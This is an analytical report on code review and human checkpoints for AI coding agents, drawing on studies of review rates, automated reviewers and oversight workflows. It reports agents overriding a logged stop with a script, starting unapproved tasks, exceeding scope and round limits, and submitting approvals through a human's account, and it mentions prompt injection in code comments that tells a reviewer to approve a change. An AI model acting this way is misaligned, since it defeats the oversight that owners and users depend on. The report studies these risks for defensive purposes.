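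The remaining human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests with a comment from a person fell from about 39 percent to 21 percent. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month and handled the extra load mostly by approving without comment. A reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment, but developers elsewhere admit to reading less carefully. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47 percent said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted more often than before, while 19 percent said this happened less often.

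The decline also affected code without an AI label. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. But among "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. How much human review a change gets may depend more on who submits it than on whether AI wrote it.

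### Do reverts measure quality?

At the company that doubled its output, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests by the end of the study, which suggests that less human review did no obvious damage.

But reverts capture only some faults. A team reverts a change when someone notices a serious problem and undoing the whole change is the easiest remedy. The fault in the payment import would probably never appear in this figure, because the accountant would notice a missing payment after a month, and a developer would then correct the condition and keep the rest of the change.

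The number of faults can also grow while their share stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, reverts 1.4-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold. They could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is weak evidence that most of the code did not need immediate repair.

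Figures on incidents are more worrying. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 percent as teams moved from low to high AI adoption. Osmani cautions that Faros sells to this market, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in what they build. He and colleagues conclude from their own data that quality did not drop suddenly, but that data on reverts and quick repairs cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

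### Reviewing without having written

Programmers have traditionally learned how a program works by writing parts of it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to this knowledge when an agent writes the code. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two tools and gave them up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. The first tool was an agent that edited the student's files directly and showed each edit as a diff. The second was a chatbot that had no access to the student's code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so the student had to write or adapt the code. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

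The students then answered 12 questions about their own programs without being able to look through the code. For some questions, they had to say which functions the program contained. For others, they saw a snippet and had to explain what it was for or how changing it would affect the game. The agent users had finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on these questions, which is by convention a large difference.

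Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to extend their own game with only the chatbot for help. They had to add another way to win, colour the players' symbols and add a reset button. Students who had built their game with the agent started from better programs but did only slightly better than those who had used the chatbot throughout. After the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, the students who had used the chatbot throughout did better. Both a more accurate first version and a better understanding of it predicted success, so the agent seems to have helped students by giving them a more accurate program but held them back by leaving them with a poorer understanding of it.

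How students reviewed the agent's edits may also matter. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78 percent on the comprehension questions, compared with 62 percent for the six who let edits through by typing their next request. But these groups are tiny, and the seven had also done better on a quiz about web programming beforehand. Their average was still lower than that of the students who had used the chatbot.

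A student building a small game with an older model is in a different position from a professional who has worked on the same software for years. The students also didn't know they would be questioned about the code, so they had little reason to study it. But many users of coding agents also accept code that runs and move on. For them, the next pull request is the equivalent of the extension task. If the employee accepts the payment import without understanding its rule for recognising payments, a later change that relies on the same rule will look reasonable too.

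### How OpenAI's automated reviewer chooses its comments

Many companies now have a model review the code as well. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer OpenAI uses on all its own pull requests and offers to customers. Earlier systems usually gave a model only the diff. OpenAI's reviewer can also read the rest of the project and run code, so it can look for effects on files outside the diff. In tests, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities.

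OpenAI deliberately made the reviewer cautious about commenting. Precision is the share of its comments that are correct, and recall is the share of real faults that it finds. Trębacz and colleagues preferred high precision because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. In their formula, the value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

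Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes ten, and a false alarm loses another 15 in time and trust. A comment with a 60 percent chance of being right is worth 0.6 × 60 − 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 20 minutes. One with a 20 percent chance is worth 0.2 × 60 − 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −10 minutes, so the reviewing model should leave it out. A review without comments therefore does not show that the code is free of faults, or even that the model detected no possible faults.

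OpenAI measures the reviewer's usefulness by how often authors change their code in response to its comments, which they did for 52.7 percent of comments. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46 percent of those comments led to a change, compared with 53 percent of its comments on human-written pull requests. This measure is rough because an author can follow a wrong comment or dismiss a correct one, and it leaves out every fault the reviewer missed.

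To see how many faults the reviewer misses, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on problems that people had already identified in OpenAI's code. It found a larger share of these problems in human-written code than in code written by Codex. The figures are a year old and newer models probably do better, but teams may still start to treat a clean review as a guarantee, as the researchers warned.

### Which changes to Claude Code a person still reads

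At Anthropic, automated review began as an aid to human reviewers. When the company released its Code Review product in March 2026, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16 to 54 percent. The product could not approve a change, and approval was "still a human call".

By October, the team that develops Claude Code was merging some changes without any human approval. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the steps a change goes through:

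1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent reviews the diff without access to the first agent's conversation.
2. A build server tests the change on several platforms and blocks it if anything fails.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Others vote on each finding, and the system posts those that survive. A separate security review follows, and any open finding blocks the merge.
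4. A model classifies the change by risk and decides whether it needs approval from no person, one or two.
5. The server repeats the checks on the latest version of the project and merges the change.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and the company then releases it gradually. The team can switch off a new feature or revert the change if something goes wrong.

According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's response to the team's post, some parts of the program always need a person's approval, including billing, the program that installs updates and the files that control the automated checks. An agent's approval is never accepted as a substitute.

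The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. In that case no colleague reads the code, and the author may not have written it, since Claude writes about 90 percent of Claude Code. Agents also do much of the work that follows a review. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that an agent can fix a problem a reviewer has found and update the pull request before the author returns. This saves the author time but removes a chance to learn why the first version was wrong.

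Repeated automated review does not always settle a change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. paddo reports that the automated reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns past incidents into test cases and keeps a change to the reviewer only if it improves its score on them.

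Wang reports that merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. This is encouraging, but the number of reverts may have grown. If the volume exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40 percent, there would be 20 percent more reverts. A team can also switch off a faulty feature instead of reverting the code. The models improved over the same months, so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the review process.

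### What reviewers from one model family can miss

In the Claude Code team's process, Claude writes most of the code, looks for bugs in it and votes on the findings. Additional reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 20 percent of faults will together miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, but the second adds nothing if they always miss the same faults.

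There is still little evidence on how much the mistakes of related models overlap. In tests on real changes from one project, the developer paddo found that Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while a Gemini model passed them every time. Paddo's logs also contained 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice after a payment service timed out. About one in four of the second models' findings were wrong.

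These counts probably overstate the benefit of using a different model for the second review. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some bugs entered the code between the two reviews. Also, paddo did not compare the results with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

Osmani describes an engineer's trial of four commercial review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, of which 93.4 percent were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. Using several tools produces more comments, but low overlap can also come from false alarms, which differ from tool to tool.

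OpenAI's reviewer and the Codex model that writes code are the same underlying model. The reviewer found a lower share of the known faults in Codex's code, which is consistent with a shared blind spot, but those faults may have been harder to find. Either way, a model from another company can help only with faults that are visible in the material it receives.

### The argument for ending mandatory human review

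Organisations disagree about whether people should review agents' code. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". They also cite guidelines from the Debian operating system project and the security organisation OWASP that require human review of every pull request.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes the most direct case for dropping the requirement. His argument has five premises:

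1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce a common style, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes.
2. Agents can serve each of these purposes at lower cost and on a larger scale than people.
3. Human review of agent-written code provides little assurance, because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests.
4. People cannot review code as fast as agents write it, so mandatory review holds up everything else.
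5. As agents find more defects, human reviewers catch fewer that the agents missed, but their time costs as much as before.

He concludes that an independent agent should review routine changes. People would step in when the agent is uncertain or a change exceeds a set level of risk. They would also still make decisions about new architecture and about regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

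The premises about human reviewers are well supported. At the company that doubled its output, people handled the extra load mainly by silently approving changes, and at Anthropic's volume, reviewers could not read everything. But weak human review does not prove that agents review better. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, which measures how well agents repair software, not how well they judge repairs, and hundreds of wrong patches have passed its tests. He also calls agents' reviews deterministic, yet Claude Code's automated action reviewer gave different verdicts when researchers resubmitted the same actions.

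Monperrus acknowledges that agents may share blind spots. He proposes requiring several agents with different models to agree, and using specialised models for security. Unlike a human reviewer, an agent might also obey an instruction that someone has hidden in a code comment telling it to approve the change, and Monperrus admits that there is no complete defence against this.

On accountability, Osmani points out that nobody can call a model at three in the morning when the software fails. Monperrus replies that ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release, not in the review of each change. A developer who signs off on unread code gives the company someone to blame but has not judged the change. Developers can take responsibility without reading every line, and on the Claude Code team a change's author monitors it after release. But when something goes wrong,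 that developer has to understand the code well enough to direct the repair or at least judge the agent's explanation.

Monperrus's case is weakest on whether people will understand the code. He expects agents to spread knowledge by writing explanations on request. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the agent users had both diffs and summaries of the agent's work, but they still understood their programs less well than the students who wrote the code. Monperrus offers no separate argument that agents can keep a team aware of changes, though he recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace the conversations that review used to prompt. One developer told Newman and colleagues that code review was the main way of learning what was happening in the product, and gave this as a reason not to let an agent take it over completely.

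Unrecorded intent is a problem for both human and automated reviewers. Monperrus reserves human review for changes that depend on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". The payment import is such a change, but nothing in its files would show an agent that a requirement is missing and that it should call for a person. A good reviewing agent might still notice that the rule for payments without a reference is a guess and ask someone to confirm it. Sending the diff to another programmer would help only if that programmer knew the company's customers as well as the accountant does.

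## Where should human decisions be kept?

The accountant could have prevented the fault in the payment import with one answer if someone had asked before the agent chose its rule. People cannot answer every question an agent's work raises, so a company has to choose where the work waits for a human decision. There are five main options, and most teams combine several.

| Where a person decides | What the person can verify | What it costs | What gets through |
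|---|---|---|---|
| When approving the plan | Whether the agent understood the request and chose a sensible approach | Reading time, and the effort of writing down requirements | Problems that appear only when the agent works with the real code and data |
| When setting boundaries before the run | Which files, addresses and commands the agent can reach | Set-up time, and blocked work if the limits are too tight | Mistakes inside the boundaries |
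| At milestones | An intermediate result, before more work depends on it | Waiting time, and the effort of returning to the task | Choices the agent makes between milestones |
| During the run, when something looks wrong | What the agent is doing at that moment | Continuous attention | Mistakes that look like normal work |
| At merge or release | The finished code, the test results and the running program | Reading time that grows with the code, and late rework | Requirements nobody remembers, and side effects outside the code |

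### How experienced developers divide their attention

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. They found four forms of oversight:

- In *a priori control*, developers configure the agent before giving it a task, for example by listing things it must never delete.
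- In *co-planning*, they draft a plan with the agent and divide the work into small tasks.
- In *real-time monitoring*, they watch the run and step in when necessary.
- In *post hoc review*, they check and correct the result.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward and rarely monitored it during a run. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and quick, so the pattern may not hold for runs that last many hours.

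*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna et al., 2025) observed 13 experienced developers at work for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. The 11 who were building new features all controlled the design, either by writing the plan themselves or by revising a draft. Nine of the 13, all working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions closely and tried out the program.

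The interviews suggest looser control. Developers described four shortcuts for reviewing finished work: they trusted that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output, and relied on the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer, who had been learning the programming language Go for less than a month, read every line of a feature written in it, found that they "looked legit", and shipped it.

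The difference may come partly from the setting. People probably read more carefully while a researcher watches, and Huang and colleagues recruited their survey participants from the users of AI projects on GitHub. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary way to adapt when there is more work than anyone can check in full. A company should therefore expect people to skim at a checkpoint, and it should put the question it needs answered where they will see it.

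### Approving the plan

A plan is short, and changing it takes little work because the agent has not written any code yet. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, so they seem to engage with the plans. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 15 developers called agents unsuitable for work that involves business rules or specialist knowledge, while only two called them suitable. A plan is a good place to settle such rules if the person who knows them reads it.

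Neither the developer nor the agent can identify in advance which details matter. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they explained things to the agent that would be obvious to any coworker, yet still left out constraints it needed. The plan for the payment import could not have contained the faulty rule, because the agent had not yet encountered the payments without a reference.

Approving a plan also does not show that the agent followed it. One developer who judged the agent's work by its plan told the interviewers, "I don't care what it does in between." That is reasonable only if another check covers those steps.

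Some developers solve this by approving a long plan but letting the agent carry out only a few steps at a time. Two of the people Huang and colleagues observed had plans of more than 70 steps and never let the agent carry out more than six at once. They could then correct the plan as they learned more, but a 70-step plan takes at least 12 batches at that rate, so the agent cannot work through the night unless someone is there to start each batch.

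### Boundaries that bind and gates that persuade

A boundary the agent cannot cross can rule out some kinds of harm without anyone having to notice a mistake. Many boundaries, however, are only instructions. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites two experiments on whether agents follow such instructions. In 76 pairs of tasks by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never exceeded its task when the prompt stated what was in and out of scope, but did so in 17.1 percent of runs without that statement. In a study by Dhruv and colleagues, agents whose limits appeared only in the prompt sometimes exceeded them, and one worked for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30.

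Abdo and Brom's own study examines a workflow that relies almost entirely on instructions. It has human approval gates at every stage of a project:

1. The agent interviews the user and records the main decisions.
2. It writes a specification, then a plan, then a list of small tasks. A reviewing subagent checks each document against a fixed list of defects, and the user must approve each one before the next stage starts.
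3. The main agent gives each task to a fresh subagent, with a list of the files it may change.
4. After each block of tasks, the main agent compares the project's files with an inventory from the start of the round. Any change that no task declared is supposed to stop the work.
5. When the work is finished, the agent archives the documents and proposes lessons for future projects, which the user accepts or refuses.

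Status fields, logs or transcripts record each step. Abdo and Brom used these records to study nine pieces of work from September and October 2026, in which agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks. Five of the nine produced books, a research dossier or a paper instead of software.

On first review, the reviewing subagent reported that 15 of 20 documents had at least one defect serious enough to hold them up. Typical defects were requirements that depended on someone's opinion and tests that nobody could run as written. Nobody confirmed how many of these defects were real. The counts also cover only the subagent's findings, so they do not show what the users noticed when they approved the documents.

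The file check worked less well. The main agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a program that synchronised the folder with cloud storage, and only one came from a subagent carrying out a task. The check stopped the work in only four of the 11 cases. In another, the main agent logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script altered the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the agent carried on with the next block.

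A human approval step also failed. The main agent asked the users whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the list they had already approved. The reviewing subagent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the main agent edited the tasks and started the work without asking the users. They later had to order the work undone.

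How a gate presents a decision may affect how carefully people make it. In one project, the agent presented eight proposed lessons one by one, and the users refused five. In another, the users approved all the proposed lessons at once. This is only one example of each, and the second project's proposals may simply have been better.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and had Claude Code analyse logs that Claude Code had written. They had no comparison without gates, so the study cannot show how many mistakes the gates prevented. It does show a clear weakness in the design, since the same model had to judge whether the stop rule applied and obey it. The researchers suggest moving the file comparison and the stop into the harness but have not tested this.

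A gate also has to establish who gave the approval. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Manji of a fintech startup that required approval from someone other than a change's author. In 71 of 263 merges under this rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

### Milestones and the timing of questions

Check-ins at milestones are popular with people who use agents a lot. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 software engineers with experience of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones. Another two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. The engineers worried most about subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21) and about losing their own understanding of the code (12 of 21). *Hedwig* also cites a study of 48 people by Zhou and colleagues, in which 81 percent preferred intermediate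 checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end.

How often an agent should stop for a human decision depends on the developer, the task and the part of the project. Hedwig, a prototype coding agent, tries to learn this. Developers can set hard limits, which the harness enforces regardless of the model's output. For everything else, a statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, its effect on security and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, and those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared on a list for later inspection. Only actions below 0.20 stopped the work. Each decision the developer makes updates the statistical model's weights.

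Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 file changes, using invented approval histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. A judging model classified four of the changes as ones the cautious developer would want to see. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others. Claude Code, with the cautious developer's preferences in its instruction file, stopped for two and missed two that the instructions explicitly covered. For the permissive developer, who needed no stops, Hedwig stopped four times and Claude Code never stopped.

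The test shows that the two systems make different errors, but little more. It had one run per condition and no human developers. In a separate illustration with simulated decisions, the weight on risky types of change even moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and away from it for the permissive one, under the paper's own sign convention.

Learning from approvals is also risky because a developer who approves by reflex produces the same history as one who has good reason to trust the agent. Hedwig could respond to both by asking less. It records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which may help distinguish them, but the simulated developers never got tired, so the simulation didn't test whether this works when fatigue causes the reflexive approvals.

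At one point in the demonstration, the agent found two ways to design a function, one consistent with the existing code and the other simpler, and stopped to ask the developer to choose. This stop did not depend on the learned score. Wang and colleagues argue for putting control points at real choices like this one instead of using one autonomy setting for the whole run. If the agent in the payment run had stopped every ten minutes or every three edits, the developer might have missed the failed test.

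### Stepping in when something looks wrong

A person who intervenes only when something looks wrong needs warning signs. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly used indirect ones, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. The agent's explanations were less useful as a warning. One developer estimated that about ten percent of them were wrong but sounded just as confident as the rest.

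Correcting an agent during a run is not always efficient. One developer found that the agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop the run, improve the request and start again. Restarting a ten-minute task wastes little, but restarting a long one could discard hours of work.

An observer would have had no reason to interrupt the payment run. A test failed, the agent changed the code and the test passed, as normally happens in programming. Being able to interrupt an agent helps when it repeats itself or starts deleting files, but offers little protection against a mistake that looks plausible.

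### A healthcare platform run by someone who did not write code

Deciding whether to release software is hardest for a person who cannot read the code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator in this position. She had no formal training in software and used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform supports note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and handles access control, backups and audits. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice in 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

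She had not designed her method of oversight in advance. It grew as failures exposed gaps, until a typical change went through these steps:

1. The agent read the project's rulebook, task lists and saved procedures, because each session started without any memory of the last.
2. The operator described what she wanted and approved or revised the agent's approach.
3. The agent wrote the code and ran the project's tests.
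4. A separate agent, with no access to the first one's conversation, reviewed the change.
5. The operator tried the change in staging, a private copy of the platform.
6. She decided whether to release it.

She could also order a wider audit by fresh agents or ask models from several companies a difficult question, which they answered without seeing one another's replies. When she confirmed a fault, the agent fixed it, looked for similar ones elsewhere and, where appropriate, added a test. Agents could propose lessons for the rulebook, but only she could accept them.

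The operator delegated nearly all the technical work but kept control of releases, lasting project rules and production data (the real records). File permissions and the system's design kept the agents away from those records, so this limit did not depend on the agents' cooperation. Control of the rules mattered because a bad rule affects every later session. In 320 runs by Xu and Wu, cited by Abdo and Brom, agents that received no correction followed an outdated instruction file rather than the existing code in 90.1 percent of their choices.

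The operator also told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, she had the failure it was meant to detect recreated on purpose and confirmed that the test then failed. Someone who cannot read a test can still judge it this way, but only for failures that someone has thought of.

Ferris and Bonilla later compared her collection of checks with four published sets of security requirements that she had not consulted. The checks covered 69 of 84 items (82.1 percent). This is a good result for a collection that grew out of incidents and reviews, but the standards are public and the models may have learned them in training. Covering an item also does not prove that the platform is secure in that respect.

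The worst surprises came from the checks themselves. Ferris and Bonilla draw four recurring concerns from them, which work as questions about any check.

| Question | What happened on the platform |
|---|---|
| Does the check observe the outcome itself? | Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. |
| Is there evidence that it ran? | An audit stopped running without reporting a failure. |
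| Do missing results stay visible? | A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. |
| Can a wrong result cause harm before a person sees it? | A monitor mistook long but legitimate jobs for failures and repeatedly started an automatic repair, which disrupted operations. |

A miscalculated pass rate is the easiest of these errors to overlook. Suppose 45 of a system's 50 checks pass and the other five crash before returning a result. The pass rate is 100 percent if the report counts only the checks that finished, but 90 percent if it counts all 50 that should have run. The person reading the report needs the 90 percent figure and the names of the five checks that crashed.

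Staging worked well for anything the operator could see, such as a page or a scheduling step. The clearest failures involved things she could know about only through other software. She could check a backup directly by restoring it to a separate machine and looking for the expected records.

The case covers one operator and one platform. The operator helped create both the software and the method of overseeing it, so her account may be too favourable. The agents that reviewed code came from the same model family as the one that wrote it and may have shared its blind spots. Ferris and Bonilla did not assess whether the platform complied with health-privacy law, and they had no comparison to show whether the method reduced faults. The case is better evidence of how checks can mislead than of how well the whole arrangement works.

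### Five kinds of action in the payment import

A company can decide where to ask a person by estimating what a mistake would cost if nobody were asked. Suppose the employee also wants the agent to delete the duplicate payments left in the live database by the night of the crash. For each kind of action, the company estimates three things: the harm if the action is wrong, the share of that harm it could not undo later, and the chance that no other check would notice in time. Multiplying them gives the exposure:

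exposure = harm × share that cannot be undone × chance that nothing else notices.

All the figures here are invented.

| Kind of action | Harm if wrong | Share that cannot be undone | Chance that nothing else notices | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old duplicates from the live database | €20,000 | 50% | 80% | €8,000 |
| Choose the rule for payments without a reference | €5,000 | 40% | 90% | €1,800 |
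| Release the new import | €5,000 | 30% | 50% | €750 |
| Make an ordinary edit to the import code | €2,000 | 20% | 10% | €40 |
| Run the tests in the sandbox | €10 | 100% | 10% | €1 |

A person should decide on deletions, rules and releases. The agent can make ordinary edits and run tests without approval, because a mistake in the code will probably make a test fail and the sandbox limits the damage from a bad command.

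The exposure is only part of the calculation, since asking helps only if the person recognises the mistake. The value of asking is

chance of a mistake × exposure × chance that the person catches it − cost of the person's time.

Suppose the agent's rule has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the accountant would catch the mistake 90 percent of the time, asking is worth 0.2 × 1,800 × 0.9 = €324 before the cost of the accountant's time. A programmer who sees only the changed line might catch it 10 percent of the time, so asking the programmer is worth €36. In this case, choosing the right person and asking a clear question matter more than adding another reviewer.

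The company can also reduce the exposure instead of asking for a decision. If it makes a backup just before the deletion and confirms that it can restore the backup, the share that cannot be undone might fall from 50 to 5 percent. That would reduce the exposure to €800, less than for the rule on payments without a reference. The deletion would still deserve a decision, but no longer the most important one.

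The ranking is hard to apply in practice because the harness can easily detect a deletion or a release, but the choice of a rule looks like any other file edit. Permission settings based on action type would therefore put the €1,800 decision in the €40 row. To stop at the right moment, the agent has to recognise that it is guessing about the business and say so. A standing instruction to ask before deciding what makes two payments the same would help, but someone would have to foresee the problem to write it.

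### Fewer checkpoints or more?

The strongest argument for fewer checkpoints is that people do not use most of them well. The testers who worked with Claude Code missed most dangerous commands, and they missed more as prompts accumulated. An unnecessary prompt may therefore make a person pay less attention to the next one.

A person with fewer decisions to make can also spend more time on each. At one minute each, the 720 manual approvals in OpenAI's sample would take 12 hours. Spending an hour on each of the three decisions left after automated review would take only three hours. The saving is worthwhile only if those three include the decisions that matter, and the sample does not show whether they do.

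One reason for more human checkpoints is that automated checks can fail together, for example when the agents that write, test and review the code all misread the same request. The operator of the healthcare platform had tests, monitors and reviewing agents, but several of them gave false reassurance. More checks of the same kind would have added reassuring results without adding as much evidence.

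This argument supports bringing in people who know something the agents do not. It gives much less support to a second approval from someone who reads the same diff with the same information. A company also cannot assume that people will make up for removed checkpoints on their own, since a survey of 203 developers found no sign that they do.

Responsibility is the other reason to keep people involved. One developer in Huang and colleagues' survey reviewed agents' work independently because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables". Another told Dhanorkar and colleagues that coworkers make decisions in meetings assuming that a developer knows exactly how the code works. A checkpoint supports this responsibility only if the person has the time, evidence and authority to refuse.

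The evidence favours a few firm human checkpoints over frequent approval. These belong before actions that could cause harm the company cannot easily undo, at choices that depend on knowledge outside the project, and before release. Automated limits can cover routine actions in between. No study has yet compared this arrangement with the alternatives on the same real projects, so this is a judgement from separate pieces of evidence.

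A dispute about outages at Amazon in March 2026 shows why the choice of which decisions to leave to humans should depend on the possible damage and not just on whether AI wrote the code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that four serious incidents hit the company's retail website in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document named changes assisted by generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was written. The Decoder, citing the same newspaper, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes.

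Amazon rejects much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that its systems allowed an engineering team's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. It told Roytburg that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI. However, it also attributes the incident to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the cause was unrelated to AI.

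If Amazon's account is right, a rule requiring senior approval of AI-written code would not have applied, because a person made the change. A limit on how far one mistake could spread would have helped whether a person or an AI made it. If the newspaper's account is right, approval by senior engineers might have caught some faulty changes, but it would also have sent every AI-assisted change to the people with the least time to read it. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the retail website's infrastructure, proposed the narrower measure of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping service.
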